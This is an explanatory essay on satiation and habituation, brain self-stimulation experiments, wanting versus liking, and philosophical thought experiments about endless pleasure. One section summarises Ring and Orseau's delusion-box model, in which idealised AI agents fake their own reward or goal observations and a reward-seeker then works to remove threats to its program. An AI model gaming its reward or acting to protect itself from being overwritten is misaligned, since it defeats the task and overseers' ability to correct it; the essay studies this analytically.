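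A short-sighted agent in this model can make the same mistake as the diner who considered only tonight's meal. In another example, a person chooses between two goods over ten periods. One is more enjoyable but causes satiation and slow habituation, while the other causes neither. If she always takes whichever good is better at the moment, she chooses the first all ten times and gets a total of 3.91, which ranks 88th among the 1,024 possible sequences. The best sequence starts by alternating and gives 4.16. Alternating until the last period gives 4.12 and requires no calculation.

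### Experiments on repetition

The quick fall in enjoyment is easy to produce in a laboratory. Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011), in *Is variety the spice of life?*, describe a 1999 study in which people heard 45 seconds of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession and were clearly enjoying it less after the sixth. The same effect occurs in other senses. In *Touch Satiety*, people found stroking much less pleasant by the end of 50 minutes when the speed stayed constant.

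Galak and colleagues then tested whether variety still helps when people have time to recover. They asked 106 people to choose their three favourite songs from a list. Some then heard their top choice nine times, while others heard a mixture of all three, also with nine plays in total. When the songs played without a break, people enjoyed the mixture more, even though it included songs they liked less. With a minute between songs, they enjoyed the repeated favourite more.

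This is roughly what the satiation model predicts. In *Satiation in Discounted Utility* (2007), Baucells and Sarin note that their model coincides with discounted utility when the intervals are long enough for no satiation to carry over, and a person described by discounted utility should choose her favourite every time. Surprisingly, one minute was long enough for songs, but that doesn't tell us how long someone would need to recover from a career.

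People also tend to expect repetition to be less enjoyable than it is. O'Brien (2019), in *Enjoy It Again*, reports seven studies with 3,356 participants. In the first, researchers stopped visitors as they left a genetics exhibit at a Chicago science museum. Some rated their visit and predicted how much they would enjoy going round again immediately, while others went round again. Those who predicted expected the second visit to be duller, but those who went again enjoyed it as much as the first.

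In another of the studies, described in *Repeat* on the psychology blog Everyday Psych, students watched a film of their choice at home and watched it again the following night. They enjoyed it less the second time, but the drop was smaller than other students had predicted. This mistake can lead people to give up money or enjoyment. Chicago Booth's *Time May Be the Best Treatment for Jealousy* reports that 92 per cent of participants who had watched a virtual city tour chose a new city over a repeat, and most would give up part of their payment, 12 per cent on average, to avoid the repeat. In a further study, 61 of 81 people preferred their phones to another ten minutes of a game they had just played, though people who carried on playing ended up happier.

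O'Brien attributes the error mainly to details that people miss the first time. When they imagine a second visit, they can replay only what they noticed on the first, so they leave out whatever they would discover. The more complex an experience was, the more they underestimated how much they would enjoy repeating it. This fits Gorman's account of how an activity holds someone's interest. It also suggests a limit, because each visit leaves fewer details to discover, so enjoying a second visit to a museum is weak evidence that someone would enjoy the two-hundredth.

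Trials lasting longer than an afternoon give mixed results. Redden's chapter on satiation, *Desire over Time* (2015), cites a study in which people ate the same macaroni cheese once a week for five weeks without tiring of it. In another, people ate an unfamiliar yogurt every day for a week and came to like it more, although they had expected to like it less. A weight-loss trial, *Can the Palatability of Healthy, Satiety-Promoting Foods Increase with Repeated Exposure*, gave 42 people high-fibre foods for six weeks, and their pleasantness ratings for these foods rose by about 4 per cent.

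Liking fell in a longer trial of daily snacks, *Effects of daily almond consumption on glycaemia in adults with elevated risk*. After 16 weeks, almond eaters liked almonds 9 per cent less, and pretzel eaters liked pretzels 34 per cent less. Neither group changed its opinion of the other group's snack, so participants were tiring of the particular food they ate, not of snacks or the trial in general. The difference between weekly macaroni and daily pretzels also fits the satiation model, since the macaroni eaters had seven times as long to recover between servings.

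### Memory and perceived variety

Galak, Redden and Kruger (2009) found in *Variety Amnesia* that recovery depends partly on what people remember. The satiation equation leaves this out and makes recovery depend only on time. Participants listened to the chorus of a favourite song 20 times in a row and enjoyed it much less by the end. When they came back three weeks later, according to the University of Minnesota's account of the study, *Sick of the same old thing?* (2009), half of them first listed the television programmes they had seen since, and were still as tired of the song as before. The other half listed the musicians they had heard since, and their enjoyment recovered almost completely.

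The researchers found the same effect with other pleasures. Scientific American's *Mixing memory with reality can bring pleasure to the routine* reports that people were more eager to see a close friend after thinking about time spent with other friends, and that a favourite jellybean tasted better after they recalled the other sweets they had eaten.

A three-week break helped the listeners who thought about television less than a one-minute break helped those in the study of spaced songs. The two results may be compatible, since a short break might prevent satiation more easily than a long one reverses it. Even so, a model in which a fixed share of satiation wears off each period can't explain why two groups that had waited equally long recovered so differently. To explain the difference, the retention factor would have to depend on what a person has been thinking about.

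Redden collects further evidence that satiation is partly a judgement about one's own past. People satiate less if distraction or amnesia has weakened their memory of what they consumed, and more if an inaccurate clock makes their last helping seem recent. People who eat an assortment of jellybeans tire of them more slowly if the beans are labelled by flavour instead of just as "jellybean". These findings give some support to Bruckner's claim that forgetting would protect an immortal from tedium. They also suggest that an immortal could get some of the benefit without forgetting, by paying attention to how varied her life has been.

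Tricks of this sort may not work indefinitely. *Bored?* (O'Brien, 2026) describes an experiment in which people who ate popcorn with chopsticks enjoyed it more than people who used their hands. The advantage had disappeared by the second round, because chopsticks were no longer new. An immortal who relied on such tricks would need a steady supply of new ones.

How quickly enjoyment fades may depend more on what a person thinks she is doing than on how she does it. O'Brien and Kassirer gave people $5 a day for five days, to spend in the same way each day. Some spent it on themselves, for example by buying a coffee, while others spent it on someone else, for example by putting it in a café's tip jar. Happiness declined more slowly among those who gave the money away. This suggests that the speed of the decline isn't a fixed property of the thing enjoyed, though it doesn't establish that the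 pleasure of giving never wears out.

### From weeks to centuries

Short experiments can reveal the long-run effect of a fast process. The woman with a retention factor of 0.5 is close to her final level of enjoyment within ten evenings, and if nothing else changed, watching her for another century would reveal little more. But a slower process might be at work at the same time, and a short experiment could miss it.

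Suppose an immortal gets used to something at a rate of 0.1 per cent a week. Over a 16-week trial, habituation would reduce her enjoyment by less than 1 per cent, which researchers would almost certainly miss. Over 5,200 weeks, or about a hundred years, it would reduce it by 93 per cent. Baucells and Sarin expect satiation to matter mainly over short intervals and habituation over long ones. If they are right, short experiments, which are the easiest to run, provide the least evidence about habituation, the process that matters most to an immortal.

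Recovery might also become less complete. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) reviews how rewards lose their power to motivate behaviour. It lists ten standard characteristics of habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. One is that the response declines faster or further after several rounds of repetition and recovery. Another is that a new stimulus can revive the response to an old one, but less each time. In the satiation model, by contrast, the pizza eater's thousandth cycle is the same as her tenth. If her pleasures behaved as the review describes, a rotation that suited her for a year might fail her after a century. Some of the listed effects last for days or weeks, but nobody knows whether they would keep accumulating over longer periods.

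The best long-term evidence comes from surveys that question the same people repeatedly. In 1971 the psychologists Brickman and Campbell compared life to a "hedonic treadmill", on which people adapt to every change and always return to neutral. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) reviews later studies that followed people through marriage, divorce, widowhood and unemployment. Most people's well-being was fairly stable, but some changes lasted. These findings count against complete habituation to everything, but they are only indirect evidence about a single repeated pleasure, because someone may stay satisfied with her life by replacing each pleasure as it fades.

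Surveys about lasting favourites have a different weakness. The World Economic Forum's *Why you never get sick of listening to your favourite song* (2018) reports that about 86 per cent of 204 people listened to their favourite song daily or a few times a week. But the researchers asked about each person's current favourite, so the survey left out former favourites that people had tired of.

Some people seem to tire of things much more slowly than others. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* (2022) distinguishes people whose enjoyment hardly falls with repetition from those whose enjoyment declines steadily or drops at once. A person's pattern with one experience helped predict her pattern with another, and with the same experience later. Parfit, who never tired of *Figaro*, may have belonged to the first group. Someone considering an elixir of immortality could find out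 which group she belongs to now, but she couldn't be sure of staying in it for a thousand years.

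## What an agent does when it can give itself maximum reward

Satiation and habituation both give people a reason to look for something different. An agent whose reward never faded would have no such reason, and might repeat one act for ever. Suppose the woman who likes pizza had a button that gave her the pleasure of the first bite, just as strong on the ten-thousandth press as on the first. She would no longer need to vary her meals, and might stop cooking altogether. Computer scientists call this kind of shortcut wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send current through a wire into their own brains.

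### Four agents and a delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, ask what idealised agents would do with such a shortcut. They base their agents on AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner that considers every computable environment consistent with its observations. No real computer could run it. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation through a "delusion box", a program that can alter the observation. The box initially alters nothing, but the agent can reprogram it at any step. For example, a kitchen robot could make the box replace the view of an empty oven with a picture of a pizza.

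Ring and Orseau give the box to four agents that differ in what they maximize. The reward-seeker receives a reward between 0 and 1 with each observation and tries to maximize the total over a fixed number of future steps. It programs the box to report a reward of 1 every time. It can leave the rest of each observation unchanged, so it can still see the world as it is.

The goal-seeker gets a utility of 1 only the first time its observations match a set goal, halved for every step of delay. It programs the box to show it the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. Suppose a robot's goal is to see a finished pizza, which takes ten steps to bake or three observations to fake. Baking is worth 2⁻¹⁰ and faking is worth 2⁻³, which is 128 times as much, so the robot will try the box once it thinks there is more than a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists. It does this only because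 its goal concerns what it sees. A robot that wanted there to be a pizza in the oven, and understood that the box changes only the picture, would have no reason to fake one.

The prediction-seeker gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Even a perfect learner makes mistakes while learning how its environment behaves, and it makes more in a complicated environment than in a simple one. As soon as the prediction-seeker thinks the box more likely than not to exist, it avoids most of these mistakes by programming the box to produce something simple, such as an endless row of zeros. From then on it predicts almost perfectly but learns nothing about the world.

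Only the knowledge-seeker avoids constant use of the box. It tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, so it looks for observations it can't predict. It would learn nothing about the world outside the box from a row of zeros that it wrote itself. Later work on knowledge-seeking agents examines what happens when they have little left to learn.

Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker to a human drug user, except that the reward-seeker can still reason and take in information. They think the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker are more like human users, because both must blind themselves to get what they seek.

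### When the reward-seeker switches

The reward-seeker doesn't know at first that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box, and r the average reward per step that it expects to earn in the ordinary way if there is a box. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and, at worst, 0 if it doesn't. Trying is therefore worth at least P. If it ignores the box, it gets r if the box exists and, at best, 1 if it doesn't, so ignoring the box is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent must prefer the box once

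P > Pr + (1 − P).

Moving the terms with P to the left gives P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. It falls to 0.5 for an agent that expects no ordinary reward and rises to about 0.91 for one that expects 0.9. An agent that expects more ordinary reward may therefore need more confidence, but it won't need certainty unless its ordinary reward is already at the maximum.

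The formula gives the latest point at which the agent switches, because it rests on the most pessimistic assumptions about trying the box and the most optimistic ones about ignoring it. If the agent would instead earn 0.5 in the ordinary way whether or not the box existed, and nothing from a failed attempt, it would switch once P passed 0.5. If failed attempts did not reduce its reward, any chance that the box existed would be reason enough to try. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has already explored enough to suspect that there is a box, but an agent that settled early into a routine might never find it.

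### Why the reward-seeker protects itself

Nothing can harm the agent in this first version of the model. Once the box supplies a reward of 1 at every step, the agent's actions in the outside world can't change its total reward. Those actions are all tied, just as every meal was worth 20 to the diner with the seasoning.

Ring and Orseau then make the agent mortal by placing its program inside the environment, where something could overwrite it. In their simplest case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to report 0. The reward-seeker therefore gets a reward of 1 for each step its program is intact and 0 for every other step. An agent whose only goal was to preserve its own program would have the same utilities, so the two would make the same choices.

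Suppose the reward-seeker looks 1,000 steps ahead and sees a 1 per cent chance that something will overwrite it at the next step. Its expected total is 990. Removing the threat would add 10, while achievements that don't make it safer would add nothing, because its reward is already at the maximum. It would therefore spend its time finding and dealing with dangers. It can do this with the box running because it has left most of its observations unchanged. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker face a harder choice, since they can't watch for danger while looking at observations they have made up. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeker might first find a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box.

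The reward-seeker's aim is now fixed, but it may keep learning for as long as new dangers appear. Whether it eventually stagnates depends on its environment. Ring and Orseau describe one that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores it. An agent that aims to survive will stop taking that action once it is confident enough of the result, so it will never find out if the action later becomes harmless. Caution can therefore stop an agent from exploring even when it has much left to learn. An agent that had dealt with every danger it could find would have little to do except keep checking, like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips.

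These conclusions are less certain than the algebra may make them seem. Ring and Orseau present most of them as "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. Their argument that the reward-seeker behaves like the survival agent covers only their special case, and only an agent that already knows how its environment works. They assume that a learning agent would come to behave the same way. The result also depends on how far ahead the agent counts reward, because an agent that counted only the next step would do nothing about a danger two steps away.

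### Rats that could stimulate their own brains

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that the delusion box is precisely analogous to the rat experiments only for the reward-seeker, since the other agents have no reward signal to raise. According to revision notes from SimpleStudy, the experiments began by accident when James Olds and Peter Milner, who were studying sleep, noticed that one rat kept returning to the spot where they had stimulated its brain.

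In an experiment Olds and Milner published in 1954, a rat could press a lever to send a brief current into its own brain (NeuWrite West, *Olds & Milner, 1954*). The lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for 30 minutes, and the researchers measured the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, pressed in 75 to 92 per cent of the intervals when the lever worked and in 6 to 21 per cent when it didn't. Electrodes in some other places made no difference, and in a few places rats did all they could to avoid the current.

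*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that, after the first hour in the box, rats that got nothing for pressing a pedal pressed it about five times an hour or less. Rats that got a rewarding current pressed at least 200 times an hour, and up to 7,000 times when the electrodes were in the most effective part of the midbrain. Olds also made rats cross an electrified grid between two levers, each of which gave them three stimulations before they had to cross again. These rats put up with far more painful shocks to their feet than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would accept to reach food.

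Whether the effect wore off depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the posterior hypothalamus pressed about 5,000 times an hour in daily one-hour sessions for 15 days, with no sign of slowing. Another, with continuous access, kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward, in the forebrain, tended to tire of the stimulation. One of them pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had access for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had access all day. Olds interpreted this as satiation.

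Monkeys can be just as persistent. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a 2022 review, repeats an unpublished story about macaques that would not let go of the device that triggered their stimulation. In the story, a mechanic at the air-force base where the experiment took place rigged up a motor made for retracting aircraft landing gear to pull the device away.

In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy reported that some hungry rats starved themselves when they could choose between food and brain stimulation. They thought the stimulation might have reduced the rats' eating through physical effects, such as changes in temperature and blood sugar. Alternatively, the rats may have still been hungry but preferred the stimulation.

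In *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, Rossi and Stutz (1978) tested these explanations with 16 rats. Each rat went without water for 23½ hours a day, then spent half an hour in a box with two levers, one for water and one for stimulation. After four days of this and a recovery period, the researchers switched off the stimulation lever and played back each rat's recorded pattern of stimulation while it pressed for water. They later repeated the procedure with food instead of water.

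Eight of the rats almost completely neglected water when they could have stimulation instead, and the same eight neglected food. But they didn't press less for either when they got stimulation without pressing for it, so the current hadn't removed their hunger or thirst. Rossi and Stutz concluded that the rats found the stimulation more rewarding than food or water. Seven of the eight had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres running through the hypothalamus, and none of the other rats did. The eight had also pressed faster for stimulation than the others before the choice tests began, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the electrode's position from the strength of the reward.

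A rat that starves also loses all future stimulation. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker would stop to eat because it considers all the reward it would miss by dying. The rat's behavior is closer to that of an agent that considers only immediate reward. The experiments therefore support the claim that an animal may repeat a rewarding act and neglect everything else, but not the claim that it will then devote itself to survival.

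### People with electrodes

The psychiatrist Robert Heath gave patients control of electrodes in their brains. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"*, a paper on the ethics of brain stimulation, describes an experiment that Heath and two colleagues published in 1963. They implanted electrodes in eight structures of a 35-year-old man's brain and gave him a lever and a button, each of which activated one electrode. They kept varying which electrodes the controls activated and the strength of the current to see how his behaviour changed.

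Heath's best-known patient, a man of 24 known as B-19, pressed a button about 1,500 times in one three-hour session, or about 500 times an hour, a tenth of the rate of Olds's hypothalamic rat. Heath was treating him for depression and trying to change his sexual orientation. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that the patient protested vigorously when the session ended, and that the stimulation gave him "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth (goodwill)", though this description is Heath's, not the patient's. In another 1963 paper, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, Heath concluded from two patients that people will stimulate their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

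*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and controlled it herself at home. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the details. At her worst she used the stimulator all day and neglected her family and personal hygiene. She tampered with the device to get a stronger current, and turned the dial so often that she developed a chronic ulcer on her fingertip. Over two years she had attacks of anxiety and periods of almost complete inactivity.

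Her case comes close to motivational stagnation, since she did little except stimulate herself. But it is a poor example of unlimited pleasure, because she sometimes begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, then soon demanded it back. A single patient with a serious medical history also can't show how most people would respond to such a device, and she and B-19 are famous partly because their behaviour was so extreme.

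### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that an animal that presses a lever 5,000 times an hour is not necessarily enjoying itself. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), he distinguishes "liking", the pleasure reaction to a reward, from "wanting", a motivational pull that makes a reward and its cues attractive. He puts both words in quotation marks because he thinks these reactions can occur without conscious feeling. He also separates "wanting" from ordinary, considered desires, such as a desire to give up a drug. The woman with the thalamic electrode seems to have had a considered desire to use it less, and a "wanting" that overpowered that desire.

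Much of the evidence for this distinction comes from rats' facial reactions to taste. Like human babies, rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in parts of the brain involved in motivation. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, but they licked their lips as usual when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. When researchers instead stimulated the dopamine system, rats worked harder for food and ate more of it, but showed no more pleasure in the taste.

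Studies of people have similar results. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward, but not how much they say they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal pleasure ratings to sugar and milkshakes. Berridge adds that raising dopamine does not raise people's ratings of pleasure.

The rewarding electrodes in rats' brains often activate this dopamine system. When researchers used such electrodes to make rats eat several times as much as usual, the rats showed no more pleasure at sweet tastes, and sometimes showed disgust. So rapid pressing is weak evidence of pleasure, and steady pressing for 15 days is weak evidence that a pleasure has not faded. The current itself might still have felt pleasant without changing how food tasted.

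"Wanting" can even grow while pleasure declines. Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated use of addictive drugs makes some people's dopamine systems more reactive to the drug and to things associated with it, and that this change can last for months or years. If Robinson and Berridge are right, someone whose enjoyment of a good has faded through habituation could pursue it more and more eagerly instead of looking for something else.

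Pleasure without pursuit poses a different problem for anyone who chooses unlimited pleasure as a terminal goal. The rats without dopamine could apparently still enjoy sugar, but they would have starved beside a bowl of it. A person in the same condition, if a machine fed her and kept her supplied with pleasure, might enjoy every moment and never do anything again. She would have stagnated as completely as the woman with the electrode, although she would feel far more pleasure.

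In Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, "wanting" and "liking" can't differ, because a single number determines everything it does and the model contains no feelings. People can be wrong about what they want and what they like. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users chose between a button that delivered a very small dose of cocaine and one that delivered salt water. The dose was too weak to produce any feeling or any measurable effect on the heart. The users said both buttons were worthless, and often insisted they were trying each equally, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more.

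## Whether endless, unchanging pleasure would be worth choosing

Suppose the woman with the button enjoys what it gives her, never tires of it, and has a machine to feed her and keep her safe. She has stagnated permanently but has nothing to complain about. Hedonists about well-being think only pleasure is good for a person in itself, and only pain is bad. They would object to her choice only if another life offered her more pleasure. Their critics think she is missing something, and have tried to show this with thought experiments about choosing between lives.

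### Haydn and the oyster

In *The Nature of Existence* (1927), the British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart imagined an "oyster-like" life with very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. As Kraut (2017) explains in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, McTaggart thought that if this life lasted long enough, it would be better than a million years of human life full of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure, and eventually a million times better.

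Roger Crisp wrote a livelier version in 1997, which appears in BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster*. You are a soul in heaven, waiting for a life on Earth. An angel offers you the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, be successful, cheerful and popular, and die at 77. The other choice is the life of an oyster, which will feel only mild sensual pleasure, like a very drunk person floating in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn's life, the angel, who has long been trying to get rid of the oyster's, offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like.

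Suppose Haydn's life contains 10 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's contains 0.001. Haydn's 77 years add up to 770 units, which the oyster matches after 770,000 years and then exceeds. Making Haydn happier only delays this. If he enjoyed 1,000 units a year, the oyster would overtake him after 77 million years. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out, he would have to choose the oyster's life if it were long enough. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived.

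Discounting would rank Haydn's life above the oyster's, as they want, but for the wrong reason. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, Haydn's life is worth about 539 at its start, while an endless oyster life is worth only 0.1. But an eternity at Haydn's level that began in 2,000 years would be worth less than a single day as an oyster today.

In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) imagines choosing between two human futures, since nobody can become an oyster and remain the same person. In the Century of Ecstasy, he lives for another 100 years, all of extremely high quality. In the Drab Eternity, he lives for ever and nothing bad happens to him, but the only good things in his life are muzak and potatoes, and each day is barely worth living. Parfit would choose the century and thinks it would be the better life. However, if every day of the Drab Eternity adds the same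 small amount of value, the total grows without limit and must eventually exceed that of the century.

A hedonist can respond to these cases by accepting the sum, denying that the years add up in this way, or ranking some pleasures above any amount of others.

### Accepting the sum

McTaggart accepted this kind of conclusion. He knew some moralists would find it repugnant but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John M. E. McTaggart*, saw no reason to think they would be right.

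His attitude has some merit. Nobody can picture 770,000 years, and someone who tries probably pictures a few dull decades. She may also be imagining her own boredom, whereas the oyster is never bored. People are bad at multiplying tiny amounts by enormous ones, so a hedonist may reasonably trust the arithmetic more than the feeling of repugnance.

The drawback is that the hedonist must also act on the arithmetic. Suppose a surgeon offered the woman a choice between 77 more years at Haydn's level and a million years with the consciousness of an oyster. The first option is worth 770 units and the second 1,000, so on the hedonist's view she should ask for the operation. She would lose her friends, her memories and nearly all her ability to think, and a hedonist could count these as losses only because of the pleasure they would have brought her.

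### Denying that the years add up

Kraut suggests several ways to resist adding up goods over time. One is that an oyster may want to eat now but has no desire to eat tomorrow, because it has no idea of itself as something that lasts. It has one good thing today and another tomorrow, but these never add up to a better life. This might answer the oyster case, but it doesn't help with the Drab Eternity, since Parfit would know that he would still exist tomorrow.

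Another way is to say that each further year of the same pleasure adds less value than the one before, even though it feels just as good. Suppose each year counts for 99.9 per cent as much as the previous one. The oyster's total then approaches 1 but never exceeds it, while Haydn's 77 years are worth about 741. This is the same arithmetic as discounting, except that the weights fall from the beginning of the life instead of from today.

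This limit applies to intense pleasures as well as faint ones. Someone who had lived at Haydn's level for 10,000 years would gain 0.00045 from another year, less than half of what the oyster gained from its first. She would enjoy the year as much as ever, so a hedonist would have to explain why it was worth so little to her. The woman with the button would also get nearly all the value of an endless life in its first 10,000 years.

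Pain makes the limit harder to defend. If pain also counts for less each year, the ten-thousandth year of torture hardly matters. If pain always counts in full, a life with 10 units of pleasure and 1 unit of pain every year becomes bad overall after about 10,000 years, even though every year was enjoyable. A hedonist could apply the limit only to faint pleasures, but would then need a reason to treat faint and intense pleasures differently.

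### Ranking some pleasures above others

John Stuart Mill thought he had such a reason. He held that a pleasure's value depends on its quality as well as on the intensity and duration that Bentham counted. He thought some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, are by their nature more valuable than any amount of basic animal pleasure, and that we can identify them from the choices of people who have experienced both kinds. Parfit compares his view of the two futures to Mill's. He thinks each day of the Drab Eternity would have some value, but that no amount of that value could be as good for him as the Century of Ecstasy.

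Ranking pleasures by quality gives the answer most people want, but it may be inconsistent with hedonism. If two pleasures are equally intense and long, and one is more valuable because it is nobler, then something besides pleasantness seems to make it valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that a hedonist could say nobility makes a pleasure more pleasant, but raises the question of why Mill didn't just call nobility a good in its own right. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, whom Parfit quotes, thought that every comparison of quality must reduce to a comparison of quantity.

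Kraut avoids this problem because he isn't a hedonist. He thinks that only experiences are good for us, but that pleasure is just one of the things that make an experience good. He argues that enough of the best human experience is better than any amount of an oyster's, just as a student who writes a few A papers is better than one who writes any number of C papers. But we usually judge students by their average, and judging lives that way would mean that adding a merely good decade to a superb life made it worse.

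Kraut says the ranking needs no explanation, because our experience of both kinds of good makes it self-evident. He knows what a mildly pleasant taste is like and is sure that no number of days of it would equal a good human life. But he has had such tastes for a few decades at most, so he is extrapolating to thousands of years, just as the hedonist is.

A more serious difficulty is that small steps connect the best pleasures to the worst. Parfit observes that Haydn is not far below Mozart, other composers are not far below Haydn, and so on down to muzak. Suppose Haydn's 77 years, at 10 units a year, become a tenth less pleasant but twice as long, giving 154 years at 9 units. Most people would probably call this an improvement. After 88 such steps, the life contains less than 0.001 units a year, like the oyster's. If every step is an improvement, the last life should be better than the first.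 Anyone who ranks Haydn above every oyster must therefore say that at some step, doubling the length doesn't make up for losing a tenth of the pleasure, even though no step looks different from the others.

In *Hedonic Value*, Rachels (1998) rejects the distinction between higher and lower pleasures but offers another solution. He argues that "hedonically better than" is not transitive, meaning that one life can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. Each of the 88 steps could then be an improvement even though Haydn's life was better than the last life in the series. But an agent that ranked lives this way couldn't have a utility function, because "greater than" is transitive for numbers. It might swap Haydn's life for the next in the series, continue to the last, then swap that for Haydn's and start again.

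The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that McTaggart thought a certain amount of love was worth more than any amount of any other good, because the value of other goods approaches a limit and the value of love does not. This is hard to reconcile with what he wrote about the oyster, because a life containing only pleasure should never match the value of a human life containing enough love.

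### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a device that could give a person any experience she wanted by stimulating her brain while she floated in a tank. She would choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While inside, she would believe everything was real. If nothing matters to her except how her life feels from the inside, she should plug in.

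Nozick thought we would refuse to plug into an experience machine, for three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in the machine's tank for years is neither brave nor kind. We also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people could construct. In 1989 he added that few of us would wish our children a very satisfying life that depended on deceptions they never detected.

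Most people refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84 per cent of participants rejected it in a study by Dan Weijers, and 71 per cent rejected a more briefly described version in a study by Hindriks and Douven. But their reasons were often irrelevant. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study ignored some condition of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others mentioned responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had specified that nobody would need to stay unplugged to look after others.

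People may also refuse because they prefer things to stay as they are, which psychologists call status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine they were already in a machine and could leave. Only 13 per cent chose reality. De Brigard used several versions of the question, with life outside better, worse or much the same, so we can't infer from this figure how many people would leave in general. Those who stayed may also have been reluctant to lose the friends and family they had known inside. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) suggests that aversion to risk influences these decisions too.

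Weijers argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias best explains why people refuse the machine. He later asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine and had enjoyed herself most there, and this time 55 per cent chose the machine.

Philosophers seem to be little better than anyone else at imagining the experience machine story as it is described. Guido Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports evidence against the idea that philosophical training protects against bias. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality in his study misimagined the story in some way, compared with 39 per cent of other people.

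Crisp, who defends hedonism in *Hedonism reconsidered* (2006), proposed a comparison that avoids some of these problems. Two lives feel exactly the same, but one person really writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries, while the other, inside a machine, only seems to. When Rowland asked people which of two equally pleasant lives a stranger should choose, more than 90 per cent picked the real one. But he didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good. Even someone who was 99 per cent sure of hedonism should pick the real life, since she would lose no pleasure and it might be worth more.

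These studies show that Nozick's story can't refute hedonism by itself. They don't show that hedonism is true, because 45 per cent of Weijers's participants chose reality for the stranger even when it meant less pleasure. Hedonists explain this by noting that people who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it than people absorbed in a game or a book, so it is useful to believe that such things are valuable in themselves. That would explain why people held the belief even if it were false, but the belief would be just as useful if it were true.

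### Pleasure without variety

Kraut adapts Nozick's experience machine to test whether unchanging pleasure is worth choosing, which the original doesn't do because it offers a whole library of experiences. In Kraut's version, a three-year-old plugs in and asks for two years of eating chocolate cake. When she comes out at five, she has never experienced anything better, so she asks for two more years of cake. She makes the same choice every two years for the rest of her life.

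Kraut objects to how narrow the child's life is, not to the cake being an illusion. She would miss just as much if she spent her life eating real cake without ever feeling sick. He also thinks that someone who hears Bach's violin sonatas in the machine gains as much from them as someone in a concert hall. Adults can think, plan, remember, love and be surprised, and a good life combines many such experiences. If we were looking forward to hearing an orchestra, we would be very disappointed to get the pleasure without the sound.

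A hedonist can agree that the child has chosen badly, because she has never tried anything else. Music or friendship might have given her more pleasure than cake, but she will never find out. Like the diner who orders pizza every night, she stopped exploring too early. The hedonist and Kraut disagree only if nothing would have pleased her more than cake. In that case, the hedonist would think her life the best she could have had, while Kraut would still think it poor.

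Another reason Nozick doubts that unchanging pleasure would be ideal is that he thinks most of us would prefer a life that gets happier to one that gets less happy, even if the total were the same, and would give up some happiness for the sake of improvement. If he is right, many people would prefer 80 years in which happiness rises steadily from 0 to 10 units a year to 80 years at a constant 5, although the totals are equal. Some might do so only because they expect to enjoy the improvement itself. He also suspects that we don't want to be happy all the time, because grief at a tragedy or absorption in difficult work can be valuable in ways that happiness is not.

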